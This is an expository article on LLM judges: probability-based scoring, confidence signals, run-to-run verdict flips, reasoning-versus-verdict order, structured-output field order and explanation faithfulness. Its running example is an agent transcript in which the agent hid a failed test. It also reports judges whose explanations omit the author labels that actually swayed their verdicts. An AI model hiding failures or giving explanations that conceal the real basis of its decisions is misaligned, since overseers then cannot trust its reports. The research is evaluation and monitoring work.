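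Judges that compare two items often have a "tie" option, which can combine verdicts that mean different things. *Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has a model solve a problem three times, then looks for contradictions between the attempts. A second model, the verifier, judges each pair of conflicting claims and can answer "left correct", "right correct", "equivalent", "both wrong" or "unknown". A "tie" option would have merged the last three, even though "both wrong" is evidence against the claims and "unknown" is not.

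### What a single score hides

Even with a well-designed set of values, a recorded verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose a judge rates an answer from 1 to 5 and, when it writes the number, gives a probability of 0.40 to 3, 0.35 to 4 and 0.25 to 5. Software that always takes the most likely token will record a 3, just as it would if the judge had given 3 a probability of 0.99. But the mean rating is 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.25, or 3.85. If the pass mark is 3.5, the answer fails on the most likely rating and passes on the mean.

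Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, use the mean as the score. They ask the judge for a rating on a 100-point scale, read the probability of each possible number, make these probabilities add up to 1, and convert the mean back to the original 5-point scale. (Their text says that they turn the probabilities into logits before normalising them. The printed formula instead exponentiates the probabilities themselves, which would pull scores towards the middle. On a 5-point scale, it would turn the 3.85 above into about 3.16.)

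The TrustJudge paper tested its scoring method on 10,800 pairs of answers by checking whether the scores agreed with the same judge's direct comparison of the two answers. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, ordinary 5-point scores conflicted with the comparison in 23.3% of pairs, and TrustJudge's scores in 14.9%. With GPT-4o, the conflict rate fell from 28.0% to 22.6%.

Part of this gain is built into the measure. If both answers get a 4 but the judge prefers one of them in the comparison, that counts as a conflict. Fractional scores rarely tie, so they mostly avoid this kind of conflict. The mean made the judges more consistent with themselves, but it did not reliably make their scores more accurate. Wang and colleagues counted how often TrustJudge's score was closer than the ordinary score to a human-verified rating. On the 5-point scale, this happened in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on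 the judge.

The mean also loses information about how certain the judge is. A judge that gives a probability of 0.15 to a score of 3 and 0.85 to a score of 4 has the same mean, 3.85, as the judge in the first example, but is far more certain. If the probabilities are available, it is better to store them all.

Verdicts made of words need a different calculation, because a label can be several tokens long. After the verifier in Liu and colleagues' system writes its reasoning and verdict, the software returns to the point just before the verdict. It adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each of the five labels, then converts the totals into probabilities that sum to 1. This avoids the distortion caused by masking one token at a time. In the earlier example, scoring whole labels would give "refused" 0.75 and "not refused" 0.25, whereas masking made "not refused" the more likely verdict.

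The system acts on a verdict only if the label the verifier wrote has the highest share and that share is at least 0.5. Liu and colleagues warn that the shares are not calibrated probabilities of factual correctness. If they were, about 70% of verdicts with a share of 0.7 would be right. In one logic puzzle, the verifier gave a wrong verdict a share of 0.651, and the system replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A correct verdict on a word problem had a share of only 0.706. The whole procedure corrected 63 wrong answers and made 29 right answers wrong for one of the two models that solved the problems.

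### Three sources of confidence

Token probabilities are one way to estimate whether a verdict deserves trust. Another is to have the evaluator state its confidence, as CAISI's reviewers do. Qi and colleagues compared both with their own method, VERDI, which computes confidence from the written explanation without any further calls to the model. It uses four groups of signals:

- Step-verdict alignment is the share of the explanation's intermediate conclusions that point towards the final verdict.
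- Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side, so it is 1.0 if they all point the same way and 0.5 if they split evenly.
- Evidence grounding is the share of quoted text that software can find in the source, allowing for small differences in wording.
- Surface features are the explanation's length and its numbers of quotations, negations and hedging words such as "however".

These come to seven numbers per verdict. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learns how to weight them from verdicts on items with trusted labels. VERDI therefore needs a validation set of such items before it can produce any confidence scores.

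Qi and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. When GPT-4.1-mini was the judge at Indeed, the best source of confidence scores depended on the question.

| Question | Stated confidence | Token probability | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text make claims about the job seeker? | 0.851 | 0.912 | 0.806 |
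| Are those claims accurate? | 0.632 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Are the chosen skills relevant? | 0.610 | 0.840 | 0.877 |
| Does the text overpromise? | 0.735 | 0.602 | 0.459 |

On three public datasets, including FEVER, VERDI scored between 0.717 and 0.910 with the same judge, while token probabilities scored between 0.371 and 0.523. The probabilities barely varied, with at least 99.4% of them above 0.999 when the judge replied in JSON. This is probably because the explanation had settled the answer before the judge wrote the verdict. Token probabilities are also often unavailable. As of March 2026, Anthropic did not provide them for Claude, and OpenAI did not provide them for its reasoning models when reasoning was on.

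VERDI could still score GPT-5.4-mini, one of those reasoning models. On three of Indeed's questions, flagging the least confident 18% to 23% of verdicts for human review caught 71% to 88% of the errors. The researchers used the cutoff that best separated right from wrong verdicts, so a cutoff fixed in advance might do worse.

Much of VERDI's success at Indeed seems to come from crude surface features of the text. On one set of Indeed's data, these features alone scored 0.843, slightly more than all seven signals together (0.832), and the other three signals scored 0.715. The surface features did not carry over to other kinds of material.

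The alignment signal can also penalise a correct verdict. Suppose one fabricated claim is enough for a "no", and a text makes two true claims and one false one. The correct verdict is "no", but two of the three steps count against it. By the definition, the verdict's alignment is 1/3, although Qi and colleagues give 2/3 in their worked example of this case.

A more serious limit is that an explanation can be consistent but still wrong. On FEVER, 59% of the judge's errors had an alignment of at least 0.8. The bad record for the six-message transcript would probably pass too.

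### The same judge, ten times

Ayyagari tested whether a fixed model at temperature 0 gives the same verdict every time, as users of evaluators often assume. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all served through Google's cloud platform. Ten models answered the questions in three benchmarks once, and the judges assessed the same answers ten times. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judges chose between each answer and a fixed reference answer, or called a tie. On MT-Bench, they scored each answer from 1 to 10.

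Ten runs make 45 pairs. The flip rate is the share of those pairs in which the verdict differs, averaged over all items. For MT-Bench, it measures how often a change in the scores altered which of two models was ahead on a question.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
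| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

These averages combine many stable items with a few very unstable ones. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of items. On the other 12.5%, pairs of runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Only about a quarter of these items split 9–1, and half split 7–3 or more evenly.

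Ayyagari does not establish the cause. One possibility is that cloud providers process requests in batches of varying size, which changes how the hardware rounds numbers. The study left caching on, so some repeated requests may have returned stored replies. That would make a judge look steadier than it is, and could explain part of Haiku's low flip rate. Haiku's rate was about 2.9% in an earlier pilot, where it compared two Gemini models directly and answered in free text. Stability therefore seems to depend on the comparison and the setup as well as on the judge.

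For rankings, most of this noise cancels out. Gemini picked the same top one, top three and top five models in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the reference to losing to it. Closely ranked models could still swap places, as Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B did in four of the ten AlpacaEval runs. Sonnet 4.5 was less steady. Its top three on Arena-Hard differed in 51% to 62% of the pairs of runs, depending on how ties are broken. Even Haiku's top five changed in at least 36% of pairs, because two models were nearly tied at the cutoff.

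The limited number of prompts makes rankings more uncertain than the judge's inconsistency does. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard were too close to separate statistically, and a perfectly consistent judge would have left just as many unresolved.

The choice of judge matters too. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models, each with an expected winner based mostly on the makers' product tiers and public leaderboards. Twelve of the expected results held in every Gemini run, but only eight held in every run of every judge. On Arena-Hard, Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B in all ten runs, while each of the three Claude judges ranked it below Qwen3-235B in all ten. Gemini may favour its own answers, or the judges may differ in how they treat answers cut short by a length limit. Repeated runs of a single judge would not have revealed this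 disagreement.

At least 99.8% of the verdicts in the main study were valid, so almost every flip was between two valid verdicts. A valid verdict is one draw from a distribution, and a single record shows little about how spread out that distribution is. Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times, publishing the verdicts from every run, and using a second judge from a different model family. Five runs are a bare minimum, because even if all five agree on an item, the 95% confidence interval for how often the judge would give a different verdict extends to roughly 45%.

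## Where the reasoning is placed

A record that holds an explanation and a verdict can put either one first. The order does not matter to the program that reads the record, which finds each field by name, but it can affect the verdict, because each token a language model writes depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it. An explanation placed first is therefore an input to the verdict, but if the verdict comes first, the evaluator writes the explanation to fit a verdict it can no longer change.

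### Two factorisations

Let x be the prompt, including the material judged, e the explanation and v the verdict. The probability that the evaluator writes a particular record is one of two products:

Explanation first: P(e, v | x) = P(e | x) × P(v | x, e)

Verdict first: P(v, e | x) = P(v | x) × P(e | x, v)

The probability that an evaluator produces a particular explanation and verdict is the probability of whichever comes first given the prompt, times the probability of the other given the prompt and the part already written. The verdict is therefore conditioned on the explanation only when the explanation comes first.

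The order can matter because the two products are guaranteed to be equal only if they describe a single distribution. A language model only computes the next token, and nothing in its training forces the two sets of probabilities to agree. The prompts also differ, at least in the output format they specify.

Suppose the evaluator explains before giving its verdict on the six-message transcript in which the agent hid a failed test. In 60% of runs, the explanation mentions the failure in M3, and the verdict is "yes, it misreported" 95% of the time. In the other 40%, the explanation mentions only the clean run in M5, and the verdict is "yes" 5% of the time. Overall, the evaluator answers "yes" in 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 59%, of runs. But no single record shows that figure, because at the moment of the verdict the probability of "yes" is either 0.95 or 0.05, depending on the explanation.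 Qi and colleagues' near-certain token probabilities fit this pattern.

Suppose the same evaluator instead puts the verdict first and gives "yes" a probability of 0.55. The token probability now shows how close the decision was, but in 45% of runs the explanation has to follow a "no". If the evaluator comes across M3 while writing that explanation, it can't change the verdict and can only contradict it or explain the failed test away.

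### Early studies of order

In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) found that a model's scores can change substantially depending on whether it gives its reasons before or after the score. They had four GPT models rate 25 sets of AI-written dialogues from 1 (no problems) to 10 (severe problems). Every set contained at least one fault, such as repetition or a contradiction. They varied only the output instructions and ran each version ten times per set. With gpt-4-0613 and JSON output, the mean score was 5.34 when the reasons came first and 3.26 when the score came first, although the reasons were similar. When the model was asked for a score alone, the mean was 3.13.

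The gap would matter to anyone using a cutoff. If a team flagged every set that scored 5 or more, swapping two keys in the JSON template would move the average set from flagged to not flagged.

With gpt-4-1106, a later version of the same model, however, the score-first average was slightly higher than the reasons-first average (7.69 against 7.54). The prompt contained five special rules, one of which was to give more weight to the number of problems than to their impact. When the researchers removed the rules and repeated the test on one set, most scores fell and the differences between formats shrank. They suspect that writing the reasons first helps a model follow such rules.

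Chen and colleagues describe their finding as important for accuracy, but they deliberately did not compare the scores with human ones. The study shows that order can change the score, but it doesn't show which order is more accurate because nobody established whether the dialogues deserved a 5 or a 3.

In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had ChatGPT rate news summaries, averaged 20 ratings per summary, and calculated the correlation between these averages and human ratings.

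| Quality rated | Score only | Score, then explanation | Analysis, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.344 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Consistency | 0.328 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Fluency | 0.361 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Relevance | 0.353 | 0.509 | 0.444 |

Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better, although analysing first looks better in three of the four rows and for all four qualities in a second dataset of chat replies.

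The scores in the middle column agree with people much better than those in the "score only" column, even though the model writes each score before its explanation. The explanation's text can't have affected the score, so the difference must come from the prompt, which includes a request for an explanation after the score. Chiang and Lee suggest that the model then tends to give ratings that are easy to explain, and that these tend to be closer to human ratings. A comparison between "verdict only" and "verdict first" therefore measures the effect of asking for an explanation, not the effect of the explanation's text.

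More recent results on fact-checking are similarly inconclusive. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested three 8-billion-parameter models on claims from the AVeriTeC dataset. Moving the justification ahead of the verdict raised LLaMA 3.1's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% and lowered Qwen3's from 89.5% to 88.0%. It also raised LLaDA's from 86.2% to 89.0%, but LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right, so neither factorisation describes it. In both formats, its verdict was settled within the first few steps, and the justification came later even when it was printed first.

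### Verdict first in rubric grading

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. It covers three protocols: explanation then verdict, verdict then explanation, and verdict only. The judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against rubrics, one criterion per call, and returned true or false. The prompt set the order, and its verdict-first version asks for JSON fields "in this exact order".

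They then used the verdicts to train other models with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a question, here eight, and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. The reward was a weighted score like the one in the previous section, but with negative weights for criteria that describe faults.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with each of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B. They tested the medical versions on two sets of questions and the scientific versions on two others, using the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. The verdict-first protocol produced the best model in 12 of the 16 settings, counting two ties. The other two protocols were best or tied for best in three each.

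The count hides a sharp difference between the judges. Averaging the published scores, which run from 0 to 1, gives this:

| | Qwen2.5-3B as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Settings where verdict first was best or tied | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Average change from moving the verdict first | +0.018 | +0.0005 |
| Average change from dropping the explanation | +0.008 | −0.002 |

With the larger judge, the order made practically no difference on average. Many of the individual gaps are also smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

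Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate explanation can anchor the verdict of a weaker judge, and that putting the verdict first prevents this. The effect was concentrated in the 3-billion-parameter judge, which fits this idea. But anchoring can't explain the whole gain, because dropping the explanation prevents anchoring just as well and brought less than half the gain of putting the verdict first. Some of the rest may come from asking for an explanation, as in Chiang and Lee's experiment, and some may be noise.

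A follow-up with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a judge of the same size gives only weak support for putting the verdict first. Verdict first beat explanation first on three of the four test sets, but by at most 0.009. It lost by 0.035 on the fourth, so its average was slightly lower.

#### Were the verdicts more accurate?

A better-trained model is indirect evidence about a judge, and one of the paper's main findings is that better judgements don't always come with better training results. Zhang and colleagues therefore also saved answers from the training runs and checked the verdicts on them against reference labels from a majority vote of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. There were eight settings, one for each combination of trained model, judge and subject.

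The verdict-first protocol was the most accurate in five of the eight. It made the judges more lenient than explanation first did, so they recognised more of the cases that should have counted in an answer's favour but fewer of those that should have counted against it. Leniency can raise accuracy when most answers deserve credit. Suppose 70 of 100 verdicts should be favourable. A judge that gets 80% of both kinds right is 80% accurate, while one that gets 90% of the favourable verdicts and 65% of the unfavourable ones right is 82.5% accurate but misses more faults. In an evaluator that looks for cheating, those missed faults would matter more than the gain in accuracy.

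Putting the verdict first also gave more consistent records in seven of eight settings, based on GPT-OSS-120B's classification of whether each explanation supported the verdict. The second factorisation predicts this result, since an explanation written after a verdict can be fitted to it. The added consistency may not be an advantage. When the explanation comes first, a mismatch warns the reader that something went wrong, but a verdict-first judge that is equally uncertain may produce a record with no such warning.

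The most stable protocol depended on the test. The verdict-only protocol was the most repeatable over five identical calls. When the researchers told the judge to be stricter or more permissive about evidence, the verdict-first protocol's results changed least in seven of eight settings.

These results have two major limits. The judges were small, and the larger one already showed almost no effect on training. There were also no human labels. GPT-OSS-120B helped set the reference labels, audited the explanations and graded the trained models, so any blind spot it has could affect all three measurements. The prompts may also differ in more than order, because the verdict-first prompt asks for a "brief justification" while the explanation-first prompt asks for an explanation without mentioning length.

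Together, the studies don't support a general rule about whether reasons should come first or last. A team with a validation set can run its own evaluator both ways, and should look at the two kinds of error separately.

#### Several criteria in one reply

The order of criteria also matters when a judge assesses a whole rubric in one reply, because everything it writes about the first criterion becomes input to the second. Zhang and colleagues found that assessing the whole rubric in one reply lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The 3-billion-parameter judge answered "true" more often at every position in the rubric, especially in the early and middle positions. GPT-OSS-20B's answers changed much less.

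Judges can also omit reasons when asked for several verdicts at once. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, asked for five verdicts with reasons, either in one call or in separate calls. The judges gave a reason for 98.7% of the expected verdicts in separate calls but only 90.0% in joint calls, where one judge gave reasons for just 75.6%.

### True or false against a rating

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the true/false verdict with a rating from 0 to 10 for how fully an answer met each criterion. Training with ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. This is probably because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers, so the model learns nothing from a group if all eight answers get the same reward. Ratings reduced the number of tied answers in all eight settings.

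The ratings were not clearly better judgements than the true/false verdicts. With ratings, accuracy rose in three of the four settings for the small judge and fell in all four for GPT-OSS-20B. Explanations matched true/false verdicts better than they matched ratings in seven of eight settings. Ratings seemed more stable in seven of eight, but the formula gives them an advantage, because a change from 7 to 8 between two runs counts as 90% agreement, whereas a change from true to false counts as none.

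The printed rating prompt also lists the score before the explanation, while the true/false prompt it is compared with lists the explanation first. This difference in order probably doesn't explain why ratings gave better training results with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, because ratings gained about 0.011 on average with that judge, while moving the verdict first gained almost nothing. With the small judge, the effect of using ratings is harder to separate from the effect of field order.

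### Forcing a verdict into first place

A judge prompted to give its verdict first may still begin with something else. Constrained decoding with a schema that starts with the verdict forces the judge to give it immediately. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied the effect of this in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* by comparing verdicts read from the probabilities of a judge's first token with verdicts read after the judge had finished writing.

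When not forced to give a verdict first, three Qwen3 judges began with something else on 12% to 49% of answer pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the figure was under 3%. On those pairs, forcing a verdict mostly picked whichever answer came first in the prompt. The order of the answers should not affect which one a judge chooses, but across 924 such pairs, swapping them changed the forced verdict's choice 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the verdict read after generation.

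Overall accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. One likely reason is that a judge whose finished verdict switches almost half the time has no firm preference to lose. The reading method mainly distorts measurements of the judge's position bias (its tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears), which it inflates. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge spontaneously begins with a verdict, which requires no labels and only one computation per pair.

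They also found that judges opened with one letter and then reasoned to the other on up to 5.5% of pairs. In a record, the explanation would contradict the verdict.

### Whether providers keep the order

Whether the output keeps the designer's chosen order depends on the provider. According to OpenAI's guide to structured outputs, the output follows the order of the keys in the schema. Anthropic also follows the schema's order, but puts all required fields before any optional ones. If a schema lists an optional explanation and then a required verdict, Claude will write the verdict first. Marking both fields as required avoids this, and OpenAI already requires that for every field.

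The Gemini API used to put fields in alphabetical order by default, according to earlier documentation quoted in the forum question *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*. In another post, *Issue with Key Ordering in Controlled Generation on Gemini 1.5*, a user complained that the model wrote a country code before the reasoning meant to produce it, because "iso_code" comes before "reasoning" in the alphabet. A third user, in *Output order in structured outputs*, wanted the reasoning to come before a field called "primary_categories", but it came after until the user renamed "reasoning" to "explanation". Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced that the API now keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

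Results collected under the old rule may therefore have been generated with the fields in a different order than the code suggests. Alphabetical sorting puts "explanation" before "verdict" but after "answer", so two teams with the same design could have had opposite orders just because of their field names.

The order of fields in a stored record is also weak evidence of which one the evaluator wrote first. *propertyOrdering property*, a pub.dev reference page for a Google software kit, points out that JSON objects have no inherent order. Any program that loads a record and saves it again may rearrange the fields. Only the raw reply shows the original order.

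### When the evaluator thinks first

Reasoning models complicate all of this, because they write hidden reasoning before the first field. Call this text h. A verdict-first record then has the probability

P(h | x) × P(v | x, h) × P(e | x, h, v)

The verdict now depends on the prompt and on the hidden reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens. A record that starts with "no" looks the same whether the model answered immediately with thinking turned off or reasoned at length first.

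Claude, for example, can still think freely when structured outputs are on. The order of the fields should matter less in that case, because the verdict already has some reasoning to draw on, and an explanation placed second may draw on the same reasoning. (Whether it reports that reasoning accurately is a separate question.)

This could also explain why order mattered so little with GPT-OSS-20B, which is a reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues report turning thinking off for separate experiments in which judges helped choose or revise answers. If GPT-OSS-20B was thinking during the training experiments, its three protocols differed less than their names suggest. A claim that an evaluator gives its verdict first means little unless the thinking setting is also reported, preferably with the number of thinking tokens.

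### Two calls instead of one

Another design uses two calls to separate the reasoning from the record. In the first, the evaluator reads the material and writes its assessment as ordinary text, ending with a verdict. In the second, a model copies the verdict and other details from that text into a schema. The reasoning comes before the verdict and isn't constrained by a schema, and the record still parses. Unlike hidden reasoning, the text from the first call can be stored in full.

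The proportion of tokens that a second call adds depends on the length of the material. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a second model nearly doubled the number of tokens, but their maths problems were short. Suppose an evaluator reads a transcript of 13,000 tokens and writes 400. If the second call reads only those 400 tokens and 200 tokens of instructions, then writes 50, it adds about 5%. The second call also adds a delay and another request that can fail.

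The second call adds the risk of a wrong transcription. The first call's text may conclude that the agent misreported its results, while the second call records "no". Suppose the first call is right 90% of the time and the second copies a yes/no verdict correctly 98% of the time. The final record is then right in 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 88.4% of cases, where the second term counts the copying errors that reverse a wrong verdict.

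The second model can also make up a verdict. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to fit the schema and can make up values when the input doesn't match it. The schema therefore needs a value for "no verdict stated", in case the first text ends before reaching one. The second call shouldn't include the original transcript, since the model might then judge the case again instead of copying the verdict.

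Copying errors are at least cheap to find. A reviewer can compare the stored text with the record without opening the transcript.

A program can extract the verdict instead of a second model, but its rules have to match the order in which the reply gives its verdict and reasoning. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, searches for verdicts in several formats, arranged in levels, and takes the last match at the first level that has one, on the theory that a model's last statement is its final verdict. *PRIMEAPE* doesn't let a labelled explanation override the verdict before it. If a reply begins "Verdict: correct", then describes a mistake and ends with "the answer is incorrect", *SLMJury*'s rule records "incorrect", while a rule like *PRIMEAPE*'s records "correct".

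Such choices can change a paper's main result. *EvOrderBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell the order of events from video frames, accepts the label "A" and a few equivalents such as "A before B". For one model, Gemma 4, accepting the equivalents recovered 233 of 238 replies that weren't an exact label and raised measured accuracy from 59.2% to 62.3%. The researchers fixed these equivalents before scoring. For models that reason before answering, they score only the text after the reasoning, because a model may consider several answers before settling on one.

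## Whether the explanation reports why the verdict was reached

Suppose a judge compares two answers to a science question, and the first is labeled in the prompt as written by an expert. The judge picks the first and explains, correctly, that it describes the mechanism more accurately. Someone then moves the "expert" label to the second answer and changes nothing else. The judge now picks the second and explains, again correctly, that it covers more of the question. Both explanations are consistent with their verdicts, but neither is faithful, because the label determined the verdict and neither explanation includes it.

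As with the six-message transcript, a single record doesn't show what produced its verdict. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing something that should not matter, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the verdict and the explanation change.

Some papers call reasoning "faithful" based only on its text. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) counts a reasoning trace as faithful if it coherently supports the answer, even when the answer is wrong. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests whether a trace supports its answer or just sounds plausible. Both measure something close to consistency, so a high score is no evidence of what produced the answer. Even this is hard for a model to check, since the judges in *C2-Faith* overestimated the completeness of traces with missing steps.

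### Labels that change the verdict

The opening example is close to what happened when Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took 100 pairs of explanatory answers from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, and added a sentence about who wrote each text or when. Then they swapped the labels and left the texts where they were. These are GPT-4o's choices on the Reddit answers:

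| Label on first answer | Label on second answer | GPT-4o picked the first |
|---|---|---|
| expert | unknown source | 62% |
| unknown source | expert | 44% |
| written in 2025 | written in 1950 | 72% |
| written in 1950 | written in 2025 | 42% |

No explanation from either judge mentioned a label. The judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. The prompt listed the choice before the reason, so the reason probably came too late to affect the choice.

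*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. In the selection below, the shift is the change in how often the judge picked the first text when the labels were swapped.

| Judge | Label and material | Shift, in points | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
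| GPT-4o | date, Reddit answers | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | date, Reddit answers | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | date, stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | education, stories | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ethnicity, Reddit answers | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | ethnicity, Reddit answers | −3 | 46% |

The last two rows show the opposite error. Explanations often mentioned the writer's ethnicity, although it had little or no overall effect on the choices. Whether an explanation mentions a factor therefore does not prove whether that factor influenced the choice.

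However, the shift is a net figure. It would be zero if a label moved ten verdicts one way and ten the other, so ethnicity may still have affected individual verdicts. The percentage of mentions covers every explanation, including those for pairs where the label made no difference. If a label moved 30% of a judge's verdicts, a faithful judge would need to mention it in only about 30% of explanations. GPT-4o's 0% is clearly too low by this standard, while Qwen's 57% could be too high. With only 100 pairs per condition, a shift of a few points may also be due to chance.

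Ayyagari found that verdicts can also change between identical runs, so a study that counts individual flips after an intervention needs a control that runs the same prompt twice. Net shifts are less affected, because random flips in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

### Five versions of the same comparison

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turned this kind of test into a general procedure. A judge compares two summaries of a document under five conditions:

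| Condition | What the judge sees besides the texts |
|---|---|
| Blind | no labels |
| Truth | the correct label on each summary, "LLM" or "TradML" (traditional machine learning) |
| Flip | the two labels swapped |
| Placebo | a credible-looking badge that carries no information |
| Reveal-After | swapped labels, then the correct ones after the judge has decided |

Let X be the texts, C the labels, r the judge's ranking and e its explanation. The judge is "cue-invariant" if two equations hold:

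P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

The first means that, for given texts, the labels don't change how likely the judge is to choose each ranking. The second means that the labels don't change what the explanations are like on average, where φ is any measurable feature of an explanation, such as how far its wording leans towards one label, and E is an average.

Invariance is easier to test than faithfulness, but it is a different property. A judge that wrote "I chose the first because an expert wrote it" could be faithful even though it broke both equations. Both would hold for an unfaithful judge that ignored the labels and always chose the longer text, but gave accuracy as its reason. Tapwal and colleagues call invariance necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. It is necessary in that a good judge shouldn't respond to the labels at all.

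They built a new dataset of 1,000 summaries on subjects from business to mathematics. In most experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the "TradML" label was false for one of them even in the Truth condition. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr.

#### Proof-Before-Preference

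The researchers compared three ways to prompt these judges. The baseline asks which summary is better and why. The criterion-guided version also tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, Proof-Before-Preference, separates the evidence from the decision:

1. The judge writes a short note on each summary for each criterion and cites the passages that support it. It may not give a verdict yet.
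2. The notes are now locked, so the judge can't edit them.
3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
4. The scores determine the ranking, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

The idea is that a judge can't select evidence to fit a preference that it hasn't yet stated. In the Reveal-After condition, the judges changed their verdicts this often once they saw the correct labels:

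| Judge | Baseline | Criterion-guided | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

#### What the improvement consists of

The paper's appendix reports that, without labels, judges using Proof-Before-Preference called 82% to 94% of comparisons a tie. Baseline judges never called a tie, although their prompt allowed it. Two people each reviewed 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, so the method corrected a fault in the baseline. But a judge that always answered "tie" would get the best possible score, 0%, without reading the summaries, because its verdict would never change. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about pairs in which one summary is clearly better.

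Gemma's 22% is also worse than it looks because so many of its verdicts were ties. With swapped labels, Gemma called 923 of 1,000 comparisons a tie and stated a preference in only 77. If it changed 220 verdicts after the reveal, at least 143 of those were ties that became preferences, so the correct labels created preferences even though the notes were locked.

The baseline figures are strange too. Mistral chose summary 1 in all 1,000 comparisons when the labels were correct from the start, and in all 1,000 when they were swapped. Yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when it was given the swapped labels first and the correct ones afterwards. The labels alone can't explain this. Mistral may have changed its verdicts because it received a correction, as chat models often do. An evaluator that runs once per item receives no such correction, so the drop from around 80% to between 5% and 22% probably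 overstates what the method would gain in ordinary use.

Labels had a large effect on the baseline judges, but the judges were not simply following them. They chose summary 1 in 46% to 55% of comparisons without labels, and this rose to 75% to 100% with labels, whether the labels were correct or swapped. A judge that favoured work labelled "LLM" would have switched to summary 2 after the swap.

One measure of the explanations is also hard to interpret. When swapped labels left the verdict unchanged, the reported distance between the explanation and the blind one was still about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). A distance of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, which would be very unusual for two paragraphs about the same summaries. The paper also defines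 a second measure, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, and the reported figures may be that share instead.

The remaining tests gave one summary an irrelevant advantage by padding it with redundant text or making its tone more confident. The figures below show the percentage-point increase in verdicts favouring the altered summary.

| Prompt | Padding | Confident tone |
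|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 to 11 | 4 to 11 |
| Criterion-guided | 9 to 14 | 8 to 14 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

Judges given criteria without a lock were easier to sway than judges given no criteria. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency lead judges to reward an assertive tone. The result doesn't show that reasoning step by step is harmful, because the judges may have written no reasoning before the verdict. The printed criterion-guided prompt lists the criteria, then calls for a verdict followed by an explanation of two to four sentences. It has no fields for notes or scores.

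Proof-Before-Preference is still the most stable of the three prompts in these tests, and it adds only some extra text. But the paper covers only summaries, gives no confidence intervals and does not repeat the runs with different random seeds. The printed prompt also includes the labelled summaries in the same template as the scoring instructions. If the judge could see the labels while scoring, only an instruction restricted it to the notes. A stricter version would send only the notes to a separate call, with the labels removed.

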